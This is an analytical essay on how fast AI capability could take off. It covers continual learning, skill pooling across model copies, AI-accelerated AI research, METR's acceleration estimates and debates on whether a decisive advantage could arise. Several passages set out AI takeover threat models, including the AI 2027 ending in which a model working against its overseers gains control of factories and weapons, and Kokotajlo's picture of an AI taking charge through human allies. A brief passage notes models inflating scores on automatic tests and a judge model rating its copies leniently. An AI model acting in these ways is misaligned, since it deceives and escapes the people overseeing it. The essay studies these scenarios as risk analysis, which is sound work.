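In all of these experiments, people chose the material and decided what counted as success. This fits one account of how an AI gains a skill, in which a developer runs a project to add it. In the other account, the system learns by itself from reading, practice and mistakes, as a new employee does.

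Patel wrote in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that each skill a model is taught needs at least hundreds of experts to produce sample work, write marking schemes and explain their reasoning. Companies that supply this data advertise for people to turn old files into polished Word documents and for lawyers to draft realistic securities filings. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

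Byrnes, who doubted that any existing algorithm could learn to drive as a teenager does, has also used the example of running a restaurant. He observed that people who expect current methods to lead to general AI tend to propose collecting emails and files from successful restaurants or building a simulated one for practice. No restaurant owner learned the trade that way, and he thought this difference mattered because such a project may be slow or expensive, or impossible if the records do not exist.

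Another participant in that discussion agreed that the two pictures differ but doubted that this would change the speed of takeoff much. He argued that people would also prepare special training material for hard tasks if they could learn something once and then use it in many copies of themselves. He expected later AI systems to match human learning without such preparation, but to keep using it where extra skill was valuable.

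Byrnes accepted that the distinction would not matter to takeoff if the projects were always possible, and as quick and cheap as a sped-up human's learning. The disagreement is therefore about how often that is true. It is close to true for software with automatic tests, but not for dams.

### Byrnes's case for a brain-like learner

If a machine could learn as people do, many of these projects might be unnecessary. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, written in 2021, Byrnes estimated how quickly such a machine could follow once researchers knew how to build one. He started from four assumptions:

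- Human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm.
- That algorithm is fundamentally different from today's neural networks.
- People could understand it, but nobody does yet.
- Researchers will eventually find it, and will not have reached transformative AI by another route first.

He said that he did not exactly believe these assumptions and gave no evidence for them there, so his conclusions are conditional on them.

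He started his cost estimate from a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. The report used an estimate that simulating a brain takes about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so simulating a whole upbringing would take about 10^24 operations, which would have cost about $10 million in 2019. Cotra then allowed for machines being less efficient than brains by applying a multiplier centered on 1,000, which would raise the cost to around $10 billion.

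Byrnes thought the multiplier should be below 1. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly, a programmer who understood what a circuit of 30 neurons was for might replace it with one line of code. This is a good reason to expect some reduction in computation, but we can't know how many such shortcuts exist in an undiscovered algorithm.

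He based his estimate of the training time on AlphaStar. He understood its training to have used 10^23 operations over 14 days, so 10^24 operations would take 140 days at the same rate. The system would then gain about 80 seconds of experience every second. AlphaStar's final training lasted 44 days, and if the 10^23 operations took that long, 10^24 would take about 440 days. Both estimates also assume that the new algorithm would be as easy to divide among many processors as AlphaStar was.

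Development would take longer. Neural networks took about seven years to get from AlexNet, the image recognition program that drew attention to them in 2012, to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guessed that a brain-like algorithm would take three to six years, because the data centers, money and trained staff already exist. He thought it plausible (a probability above about 25%) that well-tested, industrial-scale systems would follow in under ten years and cost less than $10 million to train.

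Cotra gave this estimation method a weight of only 5%. One of her objections was that if training were so cheap, some rich company would already have done it. Byrnes replied that companies cannot use an algorithm nobody has discovered. His reply is valid under his assumptions, but it also means the lack of such a system so far can't count as evidence against his view.

He himself raised another objection, that faster computers would not speed up learning if the learner needed tens of thousands of hours of handling real objects and talking to people. He thought this need very unlikely, since videos, books and virtual worlds could supply most of the experience. That may be enough for general intelligence, but an AI engineer trained this way would still have to wait for physical processes, such as concrete hardening.

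Current methods may also achieve much of this without a new algorithm. For instance, GPT-6 Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 in about as few actions as people did, although it did not keep what it had learned.

### Copying and pooling

However a model gains a skill, its developer can afford inefficient training because the model can be copied, which spreads the cost over all its users. If a training run costs $1 billion and the model serves 10 billion sessions, training costs 10 cents per session. Patel compared this with a person who had to read every public GitHub project to become a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because it would produce only one programmer.

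The port of Bun showed that this part of premise 4 is already true. Rivals can also benefit, by training their own models on a leading model's answers. Patel thought this helped explain why, by one estimate, freely available models are only about four months behind the best closed ones.

Sharing skills is harder when copies keep learning separately. Suppose one copy learns accounting and another learns plumbing, and both change many of the same weights. Adding the two sets of changes together might give a model that can do both jobs, or each set might damage what the other copy had learned.

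Patel suggested in 2025 that copies of a model could learn different jobs throughout the economy and combine what they learned, so that the model would in effect learn every job at once. He thought such a model might become superintelligent without further advances in its algorithms. He put the idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in an interview that year. Sutskever thought broad deployment of such learners would probably bring rapid economic growth.

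The discussion beneath Byrnes's post included a simple version of the question. In it, ten copies of a machine with the mind of an eight-year-old each spend an hour on a different activity, such as reading about trucks, watching a program about baking, or building a virtual sandcastle. Could a single model then have everything all ten had learned, as if it had done those activities in turn?

Byrnes thought that having copies of a system learn different subjects in parallel might work to some extent, if the subjects were different enough and the copies were merged often. But he thought some learning has to happen in order. A student needs multiplication before exponents, for example, so ten copies cannot learn ten successive lessons at the same time. One reader was more optimistic, because neural networks already learn from many experiences at once, and more experience generally gives a better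 estimate of how to change the weights.

Developers already pool practice within a training run. AlphaZero, for example, learned from games played on thousands of chips. This works because the experience all trains one central model, so there are no separately trained copies to merge.

Lenton and colleagues tested a setup closer to the workplace version, in which one model served two or four users at once, each with 25 different kinds of puzzle. They trained one shared set of weights on all the puzzles. The saving on new rules rose from 0.29 with one user to 0.40 with two, and was 0.39 with four. More users also meant more practice, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from that of extra training.

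Even the largest of these groups involved only four users, one type of puzzle and a stronger model as teacher. Patel's version remains a conjecture. Copies of a model would have to learn many unrelated jobs from experience for months, and the developer would then have to combine the results without losing older skills. The developer would also need access to what the copies learned at work, which a hospital or law firm might refuse to share because a model that learns from one customer could reveal that customer's information to another.

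## AI research: a skill that could speed up learning the others

AI research could help a model learn even unrelated skills, because it can improve the training itself. Knowing English, by contrast, helps a model learn Python because the two overlap. If an AI system found a training method that needed half as much computation, every skill it learned afterward would need half as much, from tax law to Portuguese. This makes AI research the most important case for premise 3, the claim that each domain makes the next one quicker to learn. AI research is also the modern form of machine design, the one skill Good's feedback loop depended on.

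Some delays would remain even with a much better training method. Engineers would still wait 28 days to test their concrete.

### The feedback loop

In the simplest version of the feedback loop, AI systems do research that improves AI systems, and the improved systems do more research each month on the same computers. Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly new discoveries become harder to make.

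Let S be the amount of research a fixed set of computers can do in a month, and E the total amount of research so far. Suppose each doubling of E produces r doublings of S. If AI systems do all the research, then in suitable units:

dE/dt = S = E^r

For S to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The following doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research again, but the systems now work twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. Here are the results for three invented values of r, if the first doubling takes 12 months:

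| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In Turing's terms, the pile is subcritical if r is below 1 and supercritical if r is above 1. If r is 2, the formula gives infinite growth after about 41 months, so some factor the formula omits would have to slow growth before then. If r is 0.5, the systems keep improving, but each step takes longer than the last.

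Real laboratories also keep adding computers and staff, which can keep progress fast even when r is below 1. Rapid progress alone therefore does not show that the loop could keep itself going.

The formula leaves out experiments, among other things. Researchers test most ideas by training a model, and the same computers must run both the AI researchers and their experiments. Ten thousand AI researchers might think of far more ideas than they could test. More efficient training would reduce the computing power each test needs, but some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, so laboratories would still need some tests on large models.

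METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines "effective compute", a measure that combines hardware and research. Its growth between two models is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the older model's computation to match the newer model using the older methods. If the newer model used twice the computation and its methods were twice as efficient, effective compute grew fourfold. With the hardware fixed, AI researchers could increase effective compute only by making the methods more efficient.

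People can hold up the loop too. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the overall gain when only part of a job speeds up:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes about 9 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 10. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company reported that it had already met this problem, because Claude was writing code faster than people could review it.

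### Research tasks with a score

Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

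Anthropic cautioned that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and warned against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The result is good evidence that Claude improved greatly at this kind of work and surpassed what a person can do in a day, but it does not mean that Anthropic can now train a model for 1/52 of the cost.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents a less tidy problem: finding out how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computation. If the two people each worked 40 hours, the agents used about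 ten times as many hours, though they could work in parallel.

The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The winning approach also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic offers to customers, so a test on a small model cannot always replace one on a large model.

Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked several Claude models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

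Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when people chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test shows that Claude's judgment is improving, but Claude would have made things worse if it had overruled the researchers every time.

### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads," AI completes most of a task from a general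 instruction while a person supervises.

By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. A model might rate another copy's work too generously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says there is no standard method for such measurements, so outsiders cannot yet compare the figure with another lab's.

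The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% used to take 26% of the time, Claude now does it instantly, and everything else takes as long as before, then by Amdahl's law research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because someone has to supervise.

OpenAI similarly claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern." OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. Its next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

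An AI system that works like a good research intern can save a great deal of time, but people still have to direct it, so the research moves partly at their pace.

### How much faster research has become

Until late 2026, the laboratories' own estimates of the overall effect were modest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarized an August report by Anthropic, which said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks) found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement,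 in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor.

The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic's progress on an index combining many benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

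*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI help, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation.

If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.7. That is less than a doubling, so METR's central estimate is compatible with the Opus 5.5 system card. At the top of METR's interval, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 2.4, well above a doubling.

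According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and is 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR raised about its own figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

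Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview, with about the same rate of progress before and after it. The unreleased models make that explanation much less convincing, but outsiders cannot test them.

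Outsiders also cannot check most of METR's other evidence, because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR judged that Anthropic's public August report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

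Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls. Those using the best internal model in October said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's. The two figures could both be right because of Amdahl's law. If work that used to take 55% of the time now goes 12 times as fast, and the other 45% takes as long as before, the whole goes about twice as fast.

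### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) concluded that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. METR's later finding is consistent with this, because AI help could double the pace of research while r stayed below 1. Progress would then slow again unless the laboratory kept adding computers and people. To show that the loop sustains itself, researchers would need evidence that progress would keep speeding up with hardware held fixed.

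METR looked for obstacles and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, computation or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It said it was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Employees told METR that AI mostly assisted people and rarely made fully independent contributions, though there were signs that this would soon change.

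Some forecasters have extended the trend in Anthropic's automation index. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The projected date depends on which curve is fitted to the index's two published values. A straight line from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same points reaches it in early 2027. Both projections assume that the remaining work is no harder to hand over to AI than the curve implies. That work includes choosing research directions, where the evidence of AI's ability is weakest.

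Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from making something larger, finding what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart. If so, AI systems could do most of the work without having great ideas of their own. That could speed up research, but as long as people have to choose the direction and check the results, the time they take limits the gain (Amdahl's law).

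### Reed's Goodhart Singularity

If the loop does become self-sustaining, an AI company could have AI systems that are superb at AI research, and many forecasts assume that other abilities would soon follow. The scenario *AI 2027*, for example, predicts systems far better than the best people at every cognitive task within about a year of full automation of coding.

Reed (2026) disputes that step in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He accepts that AI may automate AI research, but doubts that a data center full of AI researchers, largely cut off from the rest of the economy, could use that skill to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company.

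Reed first claims that AI systems get good at what they practice. Models can outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe, whereas a single general ability should improve performance everywhere. Reed also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The company says each task takes an engineer a week and fixes one weakness in a leading model. Reed argues that companies would not need to buy abilities one at a time if better algorithms produced them automatically.

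Reed also says that for most skills, the practice data do not exist. Programmers leave behind the code itself, so a model that predicts code is doing the task. People who raise money for companies or negotiate with armed groups leave mostly descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on that material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to program as well as it does today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work, and he thinks most other skills are in that position now.

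Reed thinks simulation cannot fill the gap because the AI researchers would have no way to tell whether their simulator was right. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. A system that used such tests to improve itself might look more and more capable without becoming much more useful.

Reed's more speculative reason concerns markets. Whether people will buy a product depends on preferences they may not know they have until someone offers it to them. Even a clever AI system couldn't find this information beforehand, because it doesn't exist until the product is on sale. Reed takes this point from the economists Hayek and Mises.

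He concludes that AI companies will have to get practice data by putting their systems to work across the economy, or by building their own factories and businesses. Either would take time and money. He says his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible.

### Replies to Reed

Better algorithms might let a system learn from far less data, as people do when they learn to talk or drive. Reed answers that the big gains in AI so far seem to have come mostly from better data, and that even a thousandfold improvement in sample efficiency achieves nothing if there are no relevant data.

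That is true when the amount is zero, but it often isn't. Companies have emails, accounts and recorded calls, and videos show people doing physical work. Sotala similarly suggested that an AI could test its predictions against recorded behavior. These records are incomplete, and AI companies may not be able to get them, but a learner as efficient as a person could learn much more from them than today's models do.

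Practice in one field can also help in another, as it did for some kinds of reasoning in the Guru experiments. A commenter beneath Reed's post suggested the effect could be larger, citing "grokking," in which a neural network that has only memorized its training examples suddenly starts to solve new ones. Broad ability might similarly appear once training passes some threshold. Nobody knows where that threshold would be, or whether one exists for skills as different as programming and diplomacy.

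The strongest reply to Reed's argument is that an AI wouldn't need the practice data in advance if it could learn quickly on the job, as a new employee does. The isolated researchers could focus on building an excellent method of continual learning, and the system could then master each new skill soon after leaving the data center.

Reed replies that the researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. The results on ARC-AGI-3, which came out after his essay, weaken this answer because the test's artificial games can still show which systems learn new rules efficiently. A laboratory could invent thousands of such games without selling anything.

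The results also illustrate his worry about tests, since Claude Opus 5's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 did not carry over fully to the Witness puzzle games. All these games give exact and immediate feedback, so a method that learns them well might still learn poorly from a negotiation whose result takes six months to appear.

METR's finding cannot settle this dispute, because its estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, which both sides would expect to improve first. Reed's view would be difficult to defend if AI systems also began to improve quickly at work that is hard to score, in fields where their developers had collected no practice data.

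Even if Reed is right that AI needs real-world experience, it may need fewer years of it than a person does. Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August 2026, and thousands of copies could try the same job at thousands of companies in the same month. They would gain experience quickly in jobs where results come back within days and customers agree to share them. More copies would help much less where each result takes years. Anthropic is otherwise far more optimistic than Reed about the loop, but it gives the example of a drug's effects over decades of use, which no AI could learn in advance, however intelligent.

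## From faster learning to a decisive advantage

Even if AI research soon speeds itself up, that would only give us an AI that learns fast. Premise 5 also requires that nobody catches up or steps in, and premise 6 requires that the resulting lead is big enough for world domination, which is what Bostrom meant by a decisive advantage. The most detailed attempt to describe how this could happen is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and colleagues. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents the leading American developer.

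### Coding first, then AI research, then everything else

OpenBrain trains its models mainly to help with AI research, because it wants to outrun its competitors. Other skills follow from that choice.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Time since the last one |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 | |
| The same for all the mental work in AI research | August 2027 | 5 months |
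| Vastly better than the best human AI researcher | November 2027 | 3 months |
| Much better than the best person at every mental task | December 2027 | 1 month |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues describe the speed with a "progress multiplier." If the multiplier is 10, a month of research with AI improves algorithms as much as ten months without it. They put the multiplier at 4 in March 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September. The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which they think accounts for about half of progress, so a multiplier of 10 in June makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

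AI 2027 allows for bottlenecks. In its scenario for March 2027, OpenBrain's AI workforce equals 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, or 1.5 million at normal speed. Yet research goes only four times as fast, partly because the company is short of computers for experiments.

The evidence from engineering and other fields makes the final month the hardest to believe. By November, OpenBrain's newest model hasn't been specifically trained in most subjects outside AI research, but it can teach itself to outperform the top experts using easily available material. Such material was enough for much of language and programming, but Reed doubts that it exists for most other skills. In 1939, for example, nobody could have learned from a library that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge would twist apart.

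In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, since each added detail makes the whole less likely. When Kokotajlo and Lifland published it, they noted that it showed roughly the most likely single case and that their median dates were somewhat later. They also thought the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

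### How OpenBrain's lead becomes power

OpenBrain starts out three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. In August 2027 the leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, is two months behind, and its multiplier is 10 compared with OpenBrain's 25.

With a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain does about 50 months' worth of ordinary research on algorithms in two months. The same effect occurs in Bostrom's example, where a constant six-month lead produced a growing gap in capability.

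A lead like this may not last, though, because research eventually has diminishing returns. Suppose both developers had five more years of ordinary research to do before reaching the same limit. OpenBrain would get there in 2.4 months and DeepCent in six, so OpenBrain would have the best possible AI to itself for 3.6 months. The five-year figure is invented, but the example shows why a leader might have to use its advantage quickly.

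OpenBrain also has only 20% of the world's AI computing power, while its American rivals together have 50% and China has 10%. The US government draws up a plan to seize other companies' data centers and raise OpenBrain's share to 50%. Most of that advantage would come from the government's power to take property, and very little from OpenBrain's skill at training models.

The scenario splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using a model that may be working against them. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The model's successor becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials, and the government lets it direct a military buildup and the construction of new factories. By the end of 2028, these factories make a million robots a month. In 2030, an AI that no longer depends on people kills nearly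 all of them. In the other ending, people slow down and stay in control.

Both endings start with the same model and the same lead over China, so the lead alone doesn't determine who wins. In the bad ending, the AI is better than people at every mental task by December 2027, but they could probably still switch it off then. It gains a decisive advantage later, after institutions have put it in charge of factories and weapons.

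### How the scenario has held up

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has compared the scenario with events several times. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than predicted.

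The forecast dates moved later during 2025. Then, in April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward the date for an "automated coder," an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to 70–90% of the scenario's. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

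METR's report on Anthropic led to a much bigger change in forecasts. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR was right, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

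That is a large revision to base on a rough estimate at one company. METR itself would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam argued that records of real work at OpenAI and Google fall far below the scenario's curve, and that the gap is growing. Both he and METR could be right, since METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks.

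These comparisons all concern the early part of the scenario, before any AI takes over research. The prediction most relevant to premise 5, the size of OpenBrain's lead, was wrong. The February review put the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months.

### Ahead of a person, a rival or humanity

Most of the evidence for fast learning compares a machine with one person or a small group. AlphaZero played more chess in nine hours than anyone could in a lifetime, and copies of Claude translated Bun in 11 days. These results don't give a developer an advantage over rivals whose models learn just as fast. A system that beats an individual may also still be unable to beat humanity, which has governments, armies and AI tools.

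Chess gives some idea of how much those tools might help. A commenter in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of her reading group on Bostrom's book, described a match in which a grandmaster worked with an older chess program rated about 3050. They lost 3.5–0.5 to a newer program rated 3290. The usual formula for chess ratings predicts the newer program's share of the points against the older one alone:

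Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−240/400)) ≈ 0.80

Over four games, that comes to 3.2 points, so the grandmaster apparently added very little. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people using last year's AI might well lose to this year's AI at a well-defined task.

However, chess players start with equal pieces, whereas people start with nearly all the land, factories, power stations and soldiers. A grandmaster playing without a queen can lose to a much weaker player, and an AI could likewise be better than people at every task and still lose a conflict with them. Concluding that the AI would win requires evidence about resources as well as skill.

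### Yudkowsky and Hanson on one system pulling ahead

An AI could overcome that disadvantage by improving so fast that its starting resources hardly mattered. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. Like Turing, he illustrated the question with an atomic pile, specifically the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942.

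A nuclear chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1. In the Chicago reactor, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

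An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement is like the Chicago reactor. Yudkowsky thought an AI might avoid that wait by rewriting its own software or acquiring many more existing computers. He argued that people have made enormous progress in science without enlarging their brains or speeding up their neurons, so a machine that could do both should progress far faster.

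He also described the opposite possibility, an "intelligence fizzle," in which the gains grow only as the logarithm of the effort. In that case, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than a single copy would.

A k above 1 would make progress fast, but it would not determine who benefits. Yudkowsky asked whether a single AI, or a worldwide population of AIs, could pass this threshold. If ten companies had similar systems, they might all take off together. To leave the others behind, one company would have to start early enough or keep its methods secret.

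The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2008, focused on this problem in a 2014 review of *Superintelligence* on his blog Overcoming Bias. He asked how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could innovate faster than everyone else combined. He thought intelligence was just the ability to do many mental tasks, each of which depends on many separate parts. On this view, a much better innovator would need thousands of better parts, far more than one project could produce.

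Hanson added that people who improve software usually sell the result, which pays for more research and lets others build on it. A secretive project would lose that income. He compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 imagining that a blacksmith could create an entire industry.

Grace argued in the 2014 discussion that before Bostrom's crossover, most of a system's improvement comes from the outside world, so the outside world is probably improving at a similar speed.

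Hanson was wrong that a better learner would need improvements in hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Language models learned grammar, geography and Python from the same training task. He was also wrong to expect software to take centuries to rival human abilities. His point about sharing has held up better. AI companies sell access to their models, rivals train their own models on the answers, and no company has stayed far ahead for long. That could change if companies start keeping their best models and methods to themselves.

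### Christiano on growing gradually

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who doubted that fast training meant a fast takeoff, joined the same 2014 discussion. The participants were considering an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

A 10,000-fold increase would bring the team to $10 trillion a year, which Christiano noted was still a modest fraction of world output, then around $80 trillion. He added that a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Developers now start from a much higher level. OpenBrain spends $40 billion a year on computing in 2026, so it would need only a 250-fold increase to reach $10 trillion.

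Another participant objected that an AI wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could steal what others made or take control of a few armies. Christiano replied that it would then have to be better at theft than everybody else. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a rich AI company's property than the company was to steal the governments' property. He accepted that an AI might do well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014, but said he would be surprised if the world were still that unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

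Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it came as a surprise, but he thought such progress unlikely. By November 2026 he was far more worried. According to Mowshowitz, he now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause. He may still hold the same view of what fast progress would do and have changed his mind only about how likely it is.

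His warning is still unusual. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that even most people who fear an AI takeover think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months away.

### Kokotajlo's conquistadors

Participants in Grace's reading group also discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. One objected that disease had weakened the Spaniards' enemies, and another that many local rebels had fought on the Spanish side.

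Some years later, Kokotajlo replied that the rebels made the example more relevant to AI, because an AI could have human allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and ending up in charge. On this view, the AI needs only a modest lead, enough to help one side win and then control that side.

This is the best answer to the objection about resources, because the AI would use resources that people already have. It also explains how OpenBrain's AI gains power in the scenario, where American officials come to rely on it because they fear China.

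The comparison is weaker if the AI has rivals. The Aztecs could not have produced their own steel weapons and warhorses within two months, but a second AI developer may have a similar model by then. The other side in a war would also have an AI adviser, perhaps one only slightly worse. Kokotajlo's argument therefore works best if one developer is well ahead, if rival AIs cooperate with each other, or if the targets have no good AI of their own.

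A large lead in weapons can also fall short of domination. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for about four years after 1945, and it did not take over the world. Participants disagreed about whether it could have. One thought an early attack on Soviet cities might have succeeded, while another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from far greater losses in 1941 and 1942. An AI might be more willing than a government to take that gamble, but it would have to accept a serious chance of losing.

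### How large the leads are now

Leads between developers are currently short. The median stay at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, is about seven weeks. Patel cited an estimate that freely available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put China about seven months behind on Epoch's index, close to the six months in the scenario. The scenario had also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project found no sign that it had.

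For now, these figures are evidence against premise 5, but they are mostly based on public models, and a company may have a better one that it has not released. Anthropic started using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and announced it on April 7. Comparisons of public models would have missed it for those 42 days, which is nearly as long as the median stay at the top of Epoch's index.

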